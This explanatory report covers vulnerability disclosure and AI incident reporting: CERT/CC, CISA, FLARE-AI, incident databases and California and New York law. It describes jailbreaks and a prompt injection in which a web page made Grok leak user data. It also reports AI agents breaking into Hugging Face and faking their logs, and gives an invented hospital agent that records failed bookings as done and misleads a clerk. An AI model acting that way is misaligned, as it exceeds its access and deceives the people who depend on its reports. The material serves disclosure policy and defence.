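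Late discovery is common because companies do not always know, or tell anyone, what is inside their products. The management pages on Palo Alto Networks' firewalls run PHP, for example, though few people think of a firewall as a website. Hacktron cites researchers who found that attackers had taken over 24 of these firewalls after the October fixes. Google also fixed Brotli, a data compression program, that month, but some companies had copied it into their own software. Microsoft released updates for one of its products four days later, and others were still working on theirs.

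Makers also need different amounts of time to fix a flaw. A company that runs its software on its own servers can often repair it for everyone quickly, but the maker of a connected appliance may have to update or even replace each device. If the faster company releases its fix at once, attackers can study it and target the slower company's customers. If it waits, its own customers stay exposed even though a fix is ready.

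Flaws in GoAhead, a small web server inside hundreds of millions of routers, printers and industrial machines, show how long this can take. According to Cybernews' *GoAhead flaws put device encryption and trust at risk* (2026), researchers privately reported three weaknesses in April 2026. The developer fixed them in August and published advisories on 12 October. Device makers still had to add the corrected version to their products, and the head of the firm that found the flaws warned that a patch for GoAhead did not mean the devices were patched. A coordinator can't ensure that every repair reaches users by the publication date it sets.

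### The rise in AI-found vulnerabilities

AI has made it much cheaper to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. On 24 October 2026 researchers at the security company Calif used OpenAI's Codex, an AI programming assistant, to find a critical flaw in OpenJDK, the free version of the software that runs programs written in Java. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* reports that the search took an hour, building a working attack took two more, and the AI cost less than $200. The fixes came out on 17 November.

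But a user had already reported the flaw publicly in June, and in September another developer had suggested a fix that nobody adopted. The information was public for more than four months, but those who could have acted on it apparently did not recognise how serious it was. A coordinator could have pressed the maintainers for an answer, but only if somebody had reported the case to it.

Long embargoes are harder to justify when flaws are easy to find. Secrecy protects customers only until attackers find the same flaw, and if one researcher can find it in an hour, so can somebody else. Yet software makers with thousands of reports to sort may need more time for each. Shortening every deadline would put pressure on companies that are already slow because they are overloaded, so it would help to shorten the deadlines for serious and easily found flaws first.

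CERT/CC works on a small scale. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notes from 21 July to 19 August 2026, about one every two days, while Oracle's November security update alone contained 655 patches. Many cases never need a coordinator, and one note can cover several flaws, but a large rise in reports would force CERT/CC to turn more people away.

A deadline also puts little pressure on volunteers, who maintain much of the code that companies rely on. They lose no sales if a flaw becomes public and may have no spare time, so they need help with the repair.

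CERT/CC leaves the repair of flaws to others. Lightwell, a project run by the software company Red Hat and its owner IBM, tries to do that work. Its engineers check reports, write repairs and adapt them for older versions still in use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the two companies committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, and that since June the project has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. Lightwell is not a neutral recipient, since Red Hat sells the service, and customers of the premium version can submit flaws for priority treatment.

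The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of security flaws, on 14 July 2026. It uses AI to combine reports from government and industry, decide which flaws are most urgent and coordinate the repairs. CISA, the Treasury and the Defense Department take part, along with open-source organisations and operators of essential services. Like CERT/CC, Gold Eagle does not order companies to make repairs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

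At the launch, the government had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. The government's silence on data protection is serious because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. A month later, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first. That would be useful to a company with 500 patches to install, which may care more about knowing which ten are most urgent than about hearing of another flaw.

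### The 2025 scare over CVE funding

The CVE system also depends on government money. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs it under a contract that CISA funds. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the programme's board that the contract would expire the next day. If the numbering had stopped, software makers could still have fixed flaws, but security teams would have found it harder to match a maker's warning with a scanner's result or a news report.

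CISA extended the contract by 11 months, and some board members announced a new foundation that would seek other sources of money. The system was still issuing numbers in autumn 2026, but a service that people use around the world had come within a day of losing its funding because it depended on one American contract.

### CISA takes over its own casework

Until 2026 CISA handled its vulnerability cases on VINCE, which CERT/CC hosted and CISA paid for. On 17 September CISA launched its own replacement, VINCE-NT ("New Technology"). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) reports that CISA took over ownership, sponsorship and management, and planned to move active cases to the new platform in the following weeks. Inactive cases stay on the old one.

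CISA promises clearer forms, better triage and stronger support for cases involving many software makers. SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026) notes that the new system also records each product's status in a more specific format. That might prevent confusion like that caused by the "Unknown" beside Deno's name, if makers supply the information.

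CISA set 17 November as the date after which anyone reporting to it must use VINCE-NT. The system did launch in September, but it is less clear whether the November cut-off took effect as planned. At the end of November, CERT/CC's reporting form still carried the original notice, which described the September launch as upcoming.

CERT/CC was still accepting reports through its form at the end of November, and people could still contact it through the old VINCE. It had published the macOS note on 16 November. A finder can therefore report to either CERT/CC or CISA, but has to use VINCE-NT if she expects CISA to act. CISA also runs a separate platform for reports about weaknesses in federal agencies' own systems.

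Having more reporting channels can make it harder to find the right one, as CISA learned from a leak of its own. In May 2026 a researcher at the security company GitGuardian found keys to CISA's cloud accounts in a public code repository. Nine warning emails went unanswered. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes how he tried the contractor and a CISA platform meant for reporting other organisations' flaws, and finally went to a journalist. CISA admitted that its channels "were not well defined". In July it published advice for software makers, some of which seems to address its own mistakes. It told them to keep vulnerability reports apart from ordinary customer support and to acknowledge each one within two or three business days. It also advised them to promise that good-faith research is lawful.

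### One sponsor behind several channels

CERT/CC, VINCE-NT and the CVE programme all depend on CISA's budget, and CISA also takes part in Gold Eagle. A cut at the agency, or a change in its priorities, could therefore weaken all of them at once. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) reports that the July guidance recommends coordinators such as CISA to software makers that need to supplement or replace a programme of their own. This would increase the reliance on CISA.

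ASRS also has one main funder, the FAA, but the FAA does not run a competing service for the same reports, whereas CISA now does. Once CISA has moved its own cases, it may reasonably question whether to keep paying for CERT/CC's platform. If it stopped, the Software Engineering Institute's other work for the Defense Department would probably keep the institute open, but would not necessarily fund coordinators.

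The move also changes who receives the reports. A researcher willing to send a flaw to a university centre may hesitate to send it directly to a government, particularly if she lives abroad. Governments sometimes keep flaws secret so that their spies can use them, and the United States has a formal process in which agencies decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it. CISA says that reports it collects through its disclosure programme do not go through this process. This promise is valuable, but researchers outside the government cannot easily check it.

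American law gives CISA the authority to receive reports of vulnerabilities in essential services. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, the law says that the government "may" adopt policies for coordinating their disclosure, but does not require it to. Austria has gone further with a law, in force since 1 October 2026, that gives its national computer security team the role of bringing finders and makers together and coordinating publication, and lets people report anonymously. However, *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, 2026) warns that someone who publishes too early without permission may have to pay damages if the publication was unlawful, culpable and harmful. A maker could use that risk to discourage a finder from setting her own deadline, which gives the finder another reason to let a coordinator set it.

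## AI flaws sent through CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

CERT/CC also takes cases about AI and handles them much like other software cases. Two cases it published in 2025 were about jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a chatbot gives an answer its developer meant to block, such as instructions for making a weapon. CERT/CC got the warnings to companies that had ignored the person who found the flaw, or that the finder would otherwise have had to contact one by one. It was less successful at finding out what the companies did next.

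### A finder whom OpenAI sent elsewhere

In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, discovered a ChatGPT jailbreak that became known as Time Bandit. heise online's *ChatGPT*, drawing on his interview with the news site BleepingComputer, describes how he tried to report it. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes for other firms. He also contacted several US authorities, including the FBI, but they showed no interest. He then tried OpenAI again with BleepingComputer's help, without success.

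A finder who is referred to Bugcrowd can still report the flaw, because Bugcrowd takes reports on OpenAI's behalf. But OpenAI also has a separate form for harmful content, and Longpre and colleagues found that more than one of its channels may cover the same kind of problem. A finder cannot easily tell which channel is meant for jailbreaks.

According to SC Media, Kuszmar eventually reported the jailbreak to CERT/CC through VINCE. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024, and its staff also tested the jailbreak. ChatGPT removed their request as a breach of its usage policies and then answered it, several times in a row. This gave OpenAI a second account of the problem, from people with no stake in the claim.

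CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January 2025, 45 days after the notice. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability, and it quoted a spokesperson who thanked the finder. But in the same note, CERT/CC listed OpenAI's status as "Unknown" and wrote that it had received no statement from the company. Perhaps OpenAI had replied by email and never filled in the official form. A security manager who looked only at the status would conclude that OpenAI had not answered.

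"Mitigated" may also have been an overstatement. According to heise online, BleepingComputer found that the jailbreak, with a few small additions, still worked after OpenAI's reply. CERT/CC gave customers no CVE identifier or version number for a repaired ChatGPT to check.

OpenAI did not respond usefully until after CERT/CC stepped in. It is hard to say how much CERT/CC influenced the response, because a journalist was already working on the story and OpenAI may have cared more about the article than about the deadline.

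### One warning to seven companies

Kuszmar found another jailbreak soon afterwards, and a second researcher, Jacob Liddle, found a different one. Each jailbreak worked on several developers' chatbots with almost identical wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) rates the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but treats their success across developers as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems.

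CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025. The companies had had very different amounts of warning.

| Company | Date of CERT/CC's notice | Days before publication | Status for Kuszmar's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 | Not affected |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 | Unknown |
| X, for its chatbot Grok | 8 April 2025 | 17 | Unknown |

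CERT/CC does not explain why X heard so late. Seventeen days may be enough for a company that can change a chatbot on its own servers, but OpenAI had three times as long. CERT/CC names Microsoft's Copilot assistant among the affected services but does not list Microsoft among the companies it notified. Microsoft may have heard by another route, for instance from OpenAI, whose models it used in Copilot. If CERT/CC relied on that, it was relying on a developer to warn a deployer.

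Only DeepSeek sent a formal statement, dated 27 March. The example it had received seemed to show the chatbot revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. DeepSeek replied that the model had made up the instructions. It called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack", not a vulnerability in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections.

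DeepSeek disputed whether the safeguard failure counted as a vulnerability, but did not deny that it had happened. Its argument has some basis. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means whether an attacker can read secrets, tamper with a system or shut it down. A jailbreak that reveals no secrets does not fit this definition neatly, though it easily meets the definition of a flaw because the chatbot's output violates its developer's policy. The term makes little difference to somebody who receives working instructions for a weapon, but it can determine whether a company's security team has to look at the report.

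CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "Not affected" by Kuszmar's jailbreak, although the text of its note lists DeepSeek as affected by both jailbreaks. CERT/CC also wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, yet it listed six of the seven companies as "Unknown" and wrote that it had received no statement from any of those six. Some chatbots had apparently improved by the end of April, but CERT/CC did not specify which ones.

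Coordination still saved the finders a lot of work. Without it, Kuszmar would have had to repeat his experience with OpenAI at six other companies, two of which CERT/CC did not notify until later. But the record of what happened afterwards was weak.

### Why it is hard to tell that a model has been fixed

In the macOS case, a programmer could protect her passwords by installing version 83.0.0 of the packaging tool, but chatbot users seldom have a fixed version to look for. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that companies run most consumer models on their own servers and do not show users the version, and that outsiders cannot reproduce the problem after a repair. When a jailbreak stops working, the developer may have retrained the model, replaced it with a new one or added a filter that catches that particular wording. A finder who sees only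 the refusal cannot tell which, and such a filter may fail as soon as somebody rephrases the request.

Models also do not behave the same way every time. If a jailbreak works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a jailbreak works one time in five, a tester who tries it ten times has an 11 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, even if the developer has changed nothing. If the developer's repair cuts the success rate to one in 50, all ten attempts will fail about 82 per cent of the time, and the tester will probably report that the flaw has gone. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 100, she needs about 300 failures in a row. An attacker with a script can also make 300 attempts, and can expect about three to succeed if the rate is one in 100.

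Repairing a model is also less precise than correcting a line of code. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, altering its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible fixes. A stricter filter may block legitimate questions as well. OpenAI mentioned this balance between making models more robust and keeping them useful in its statement to CERT/CC about Time Bandit. A developer may therefore reasonably decide only to make a jailbreak rare, a result that the labels "affected" and "not affected" describe poorly.

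Sometimes it is unclear whether anything needs repair. A spam filter will let some spam through, so its maker learns little from a report of one missed email, or even a thousand. A report of a reliable way to get past the filter is more useful. Some failures are unacceptable the first time they happen, while others become a problem only when there are many of them. Cattell and colleagues conclude that people have to decide case by case.

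Their hardest example is bias. Suppose an auditor has confirmed that a model treats several groups equally, and a user then reports that it treats another group badly. The user may have found something the auditor never tested, or may have drawn a broad conclusion from a few unrepresentative answers. The developer has the data to settle the question and an interest in the outcome. It can reject a sound report by saying that the errors are within the normal range, and nobody outside can check that claim.

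Cattell and colleagues propose that developers publish a fuller model card, which describes what a model is for, what it should not do and where its limits are. A flaw would then be unexpected behaviour outside that stated purpose and scope. An independent panel would settle disputes, and an automated process would help to reproduce reports. Because developers write the cards, a company could describe its model so vaguely, or disclaim so many uses, that hardly anything counted as a flaw. The proposal partly addresses this weakness by extending the scope to common uses that the developer did not foresee. Longpre and colleagues' definition avoids more of the problem because it also counts breaches of an implicit policy.

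A coordinator must also know whom to warn. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) observed that no list showed which products used which algorithms, so there was no easy way to notify particular companies. It also predicted that if CERT/CC gave an identifier to a weakness AI researchers had discussed openly for years, those researchers would wonder why it was getting one now, while network defenders might never have heard of the weakness.

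CERT/CC sees less that is unique to AI. It first listed these disclosure difficulties for connected appliances, and has since concluded that many of them apply to AI and other networked systems. That seems right for hidden components and for services that change without notice, both of which existed before chatbots. The conclusion is less convincing for behaviour that varies between attempts, or for disputes over what a model ought to do.

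According to the survey by Longpre and colleagues, CERT/CC's form covers only vulnerabilities. A flaw such as a recipe chatbot overlooking a nut allergy is a poor match for the form, however dangerous the flaw is.

### Adversa AI's report to xAI

Other AI flaws are ordinary security problems, and their finders can still have trouble getting an answer. In 2026 the security company Adversa AI found that a malicious web page could make Grok, xAI's chatbot, send a user's private data to a stranger, including the user's name, rough location and prompts from the conversation. The user only had to ask Grok to summarise the page.

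According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), the company reported the flaw on 3 June 2026, both directly to xAI and through xAI's bug bounty programme. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no details and no date for a fix. Adversa AI wrote again on 4 and 10 August and received no reply. On 19 August it could still reproduce the attack. It published a description without the working attack text the next day, 78 days after its first report.

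This is one side's account, and Adversa AI sells a product that it says would have stopped the attack on a coding agent. But the difficulties with jailbreaks don't explain the delay. A leak of private data is a vulnerability by any definition, and Adversa AI argues that developers can prevent it with controls in the software around the model, without retraining the model.

Adversa AI does not mention asking a coordinator for help. CERT/CC may take a case when the maker has not responded, and its usual publication date would have fallen on 18 July, a month before Adversa AI published. CERT/CC might not have got any further with xAI, which makes Grok and was one of the six companies that sent CERT/CC no formal statement in 2025. With a coordinator, though, Adversa AI would at least not have had to decide when to publish, and a second organisation could have confirmed the finding.

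Adversa AI used a related technique to get past the safeguards of Google's Gemini, but did not tell Google, because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The technique's success rate against Gemini still fell sharply over the summer, and Adversa AI cannot say whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Google therefore seems to have largely closed its flaw without receiving a report, while the company that did receive one left the flaw open for at least 11 weeks. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the fix was deliberate, and an accidental fix might disappear with the next version.

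### What the survey of 12 systems found

FLARE-AI is meant to solve the delivery part of the problem with a single form for reporting flaws in any general-purpose AI system. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Four belonged to developers, with two at OpenAI and one each at Anthropic and Google. The rest belonged to security bodies such as CERT/CC and CISA, to databases of AI flaws and incidents, and to Mozilla, which runs a bounty programme for generative AI.

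Each developer's form accepts reports only about that developer's AI systems. Of the 12 reporting systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database allow anonymous reports, so a finder cannot report anonymously through OpenAI's or Google's form. Nine of the 12 allow some kind of public disclosure.

Eight share reports or coordinate with other organisations, but that number makes the system as a whole look more coordinated than it is. Three of the eight are developers' programmes, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers tell competitors about a flaw, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have it too. Users of those models may therefore remain exposed even if the developer shares the report with a supplier.

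The forms also differ greatly in length. OpenAI's form at Bugcrowd has seven fields, and the one for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. A short form brings in more reports but gives the people who sort them less information. Even the long forms leave out useful questions. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.

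Some image and video models can produce sexual images of children. Possessing such an image may be a crime, so a researcher who attaches one to a report as evidence could break the law. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its reporting process, though Google directs researchers to a separate route for illegal content.

Between June and August 2025 Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were 14 academics and nine people from AI developers. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers changed unclear terms and added an "unknown" option where people had got stuck. Most of the organisations were North American or European. Although anyone is supposed to be able to use the form, the list has no category for ordinary users or for people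 whom an AI system has harmed.

### How FLARE-AI works

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine for small children, and a nurse catches the mistake before any child is hurt. She does not know whether this is a vulnerability, a hazard or something else, but she can report it through FLARE-AI without deciding.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If a reporter answers yes to the last, the form does not accept the report and directs them to the proper authorities. If they answer no to all three, it leaves out the questions about attackers. Only six fields are required, though a reporter who knows more can fill in up to 30.

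FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other programs can read and sort. The user can download the report without giving a name, and FLARE-AI keeps no central copy. The software also suggests recipients, which might include the developer, a coordinator and an incident database, and the user chooses which of them should get the report.

This design gives the reporter a lot of control and avoids creating a store of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal. But a system that keeps nothing cannot combine reports of the same event or call the reporter, as ASRS analysts do, so the recipients must do both. It also cannot remind a developer that has not replied. Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will need to follow up with the reporter.

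Sending one report to many recipients also makes an embargo harder to keep. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on what the report describes. If a report describes a wrong dose, circulating it widely and early is probably good, since other hospitals can take precautions and no attacker gains from it. A finder reporting a leak of private data like Grok's should check the preselected recipients carefully, because a public database is a bad place for an unfixed flaw.

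### How much of the routing works

Longpre and colleagues describe a system that lets a reporter choose among dozens of recipients. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call the version that opened to the public on 1 July 2026 a demo and say that it sends reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For the others, the reporter gets a list of suitable recipients and a file that she can send to them.

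A first-time reporter who ticks the names of five developers and presses a button may believe she has warned all five. Unless she has confirmation, she should also send them the file.

CERT/CC is one recipient with a working connection to FLARE-AI, according to its university, Carnegie Mellon. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes the link, which one of its engineers built from FLARE-AI into VINCE. CERT/CC reviews the incoming reports with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team. If a case warrants it, the two teams arrange disclosure with the affected developers, sellers and companies that build the model into their own products. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the response team, expects that they will also be able to issue CVE identifiers and public notes.

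The link to CERT/CC may be more useful than the mass mailing, because CERT/CC's staff can test a claim, look for the same weakness elsewhere and press for an answer. But the staff is small and its remit is security. If the nurse's report reaches VINCE, there may be nobody there whose job is to deal with wrong doses. The report also may not reach CISA, which now has its own platform.

There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets more flaws reported or repaired. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring reporting rates, sorting time and coordination to later work. Most of the favourable descriptions come from people involved. McIlvenny co-wrote the paper with others who include employees of Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their involvement makes these organisations more likely to accept the reports, but none has promised to act on one.

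### Databases that record what happened

The AI Incident Database and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) aim instead to collect events that researchers, companies and governments can learn from. The table compares both with CERT/CC and FLARE-AI, drawing mostly on the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

| | CERT/CC | FLARE-AI | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
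| What people can report | Vulnerabilities | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required fields | 13 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| What happens next | Staff may contact the makers | Software sends the report to chosen recipients, where the link works | A public record | A public record |

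Much of the material in such databases comes from the press. One record in the AI Incident Database, for example, is a copy of The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment. The database preserves the article and makes it easy to find alongside others about Grok, which helps officials deciding whether to buy the chatbot, but its operators do not ask xAI again for comment.

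The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor lists the flaw that Adversa AI found in Grok. The entry, *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), has the same date as Adversa AI's publication, so the OECD recorded the flaw quickly. It covers the industry, the kind of harm and the people affected, and notes that the flaw was still open. It has no fields for who should fix the flaw, whether that company has replied or when somebody will check again. Longpre and colleagues credit the OECD's system with some sharing or coordination, which they do not find at the AI Incident Database, but none is visible in the Grok entry.

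Speed also seems to have made the entry less accurate. Its text is labelled as AI-generated. It describes the harm as "actual and ongoing", classes the case as an incident for that reason, and lists passwords among the stolen data. Adversa AI described a demonstration, reported no real victims and did not mention passwords. On the evidence it published, this was a serious vulnerability but not yet an incident. A researcher counting incidents in the monitor would therefore count this case as harm that had happened.

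Both databases resemble ASRS's public archive more than its alerts. Such archives are useful even though they aren't meant to fix flaws. But a finder who reports a flaw only to one of these databases has told the public, possibly including attackers, without necessarily telling the developer.

### Legal safe harbour for researchers

A researcher who wants to confirm that a jailbreak is gone may need to try it 300 times. This can look like an attack to the developer, and it may well break the terms of service. The developer could close her account or threaten to sue.

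A legal safe harbour is a promise not to do this to people who test a system in good faith and follow stated rules, such as leaving other people's data alone. In 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 experts in machine learning, law, security and other fields, called for standard protections of this kind, better reporting systems and coordinated disclosure. One of the experts explained the proposal for Bugcrowd, which has a commercial interest in more outside testing.

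A safe harbour resembles the waiver that protects pilots, but the FAA grants that waiver as a regulator and has no product to defend. An AI developer would be promising not to punish someone whose findings may embarrass it. Its promise also would not bind other companies. A researcher who tested the 2025 jailbreaks on the chatbots of all seven notified companies would need a promise from each company, and an eighth promise to cover Copilot. No developer can make it lawful to possess sexual images of children, so a researcher who studies that danger would still need the state to grant legal protection.

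It is easier to find out which developers accept jailbreak reports than which promise not to sue over them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with a concrete route for such reports. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must first be accepted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades their reports by criteria they cannot see, and they may not tell anyone else about the reports without permission.

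Those terms may protect an invited researcher while she does the work, but they are much narrower than a general safe harbour. They don't cover an uninvited person who finds a jailbreak by accident, and a researcher who finds that another company's model has the same weakness may not be free to warn that company. Anthropic also has a programme at HackerOne, another bounty company, which the survey by Longpre and colleagues lists as allowing anonymity and public disclosure, so a finder's freedom to speak can depend on which of Anthropic's forms she fills in.

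Longpre and colleagues found that Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, and sends complaints about harmful content to other channels. A promise limited to research within a programme's scope would do little for someone whose finding falls outside it.

Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers before release, so he has better access than almost any outside finder. Even so, he describes developers that listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. He is not impartial, since his organisation's work is finding such flaws. But fear of a lawsuit does not delay his reports, and a safe harbour would not speed them up. It would mainly help researchers who now keep quiet, or who post a jailbreak on social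 media under a false name because that feels safer than telling the company.

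## State and EU channels for reporting AI incidents

Unlike CERT/CC and FLARE-AI, governments can make a developer respond to a report. California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires some AI developers to tell a public body about serious incidents. Each law also gives people outside the developer some way to report them.

An invented case shows how far these laws would help an outsider. A hospital uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, to book follow-up scans. A small supplier built the agent on a large developer's model. One Friday the booking system rejects 12 requests. The agent records all 12 as booked, and when a clerk asks about them, it replies that every patient has a date. On Monday a patient phones to ask when her scan is, and the clerk finds that none of the scans were booked. Nobody has been harmed, so this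 is a near miss. The agent may be doing the same at other hospitals, but the clerk has no way to check.

### What California counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train "frontier" models, general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Under the law, a critical safety incident is any of the following:

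- Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures somebody.
- A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

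A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

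The hospital's near miss almost certainly falls outside this definition. Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it covers deception of the developer, whereas this agent misled a hospital. Twelve missing scans are also little evidence of a danger to more than 50 people. If one of the patients later became seriously ill because she had no scan, the hospital could argue that her illness resulted from a loss of control of the model. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but an agent that misreports its bookings would be a weak example.

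The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the reporting system is meant to track "severe or high-risk events". But three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, so the system will miss many high-risk events that cause none.

A much larger event also fell outside the law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which receives the reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test designed to provoke deception. The state may have decided that the hack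 did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would mean that the definition leaves a great deal to judgement.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but not the hospital case, where the agent used only the systems it was supposed to use.

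### What happens to a report in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report, for up to $1 million per violation. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

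Members of the public can use the same reporting system, which was open by August 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where they and developers can file confidentially. The law requires the form to ask for the date of the incident, a short plain description, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The hospital clerk could easily give the date and description, but she would need to know the legal definition to explain why the event qualifies. If she knew the definition, she would probably conclude that the event doesn't meet it.

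OES "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" reports from the public, so it can lawfully leave the hospital's report unread. Some discretion is reasonable, because a public form about AI will attract complaints unrelated to catastrophes. But SB 53 does not require OES to acknowledge a report, so the hospital may never learn whether anyone looked at it.

OES also has no duty to tell the developer. OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The hospital would do better to contact the developer directly. SB 53 makes this a little easier by requiring frontier developers that release a new model to publish a way for people to contact them, though they do not have to reply.

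SB 53 exempts incident reports from requests under California's Public Records Act. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. The exemption would stop a journalist from obtaining the hospital's report that way, but it is much narrower than the legal privilege that hospitals get by working with a patient safety organisation. SB 53 also does not waive sanctions for a hospital that reveals its own poor supervision.

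SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers from retaliation, but not outsiders who find problems. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that firms that evaluate models are not protected, whether they make a report or take part in a government investigation. An evaluator that warned the state about a client could therefore lose that client's business.

There are no public figures yet on how many reports OES has received. From 1 January 2027 it must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised totals. The state's register of such documents, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first report as due that day and shows nothing filed so far. The totals will cover only incidents that OES has reviewed, so an unread report from the public would not be counted.

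A low total could mean that there were few incidents, that developers read the definition narrowly, or that they broke the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, is closer to California's law and shares some of its key definitions. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days. Kris Yotam's wiki page *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* adds that the deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious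 injury.

A developer that discovers an incident on Monday morning must therefore report it by Thursday morning, perhaps before it knows the cause. An early report could help the state warn others if the danger is continuing, but a later one is more likely to explain what went wrong. A developer could do both by sending a short notice first and a fuller account later, and California's law already allows amended reports.

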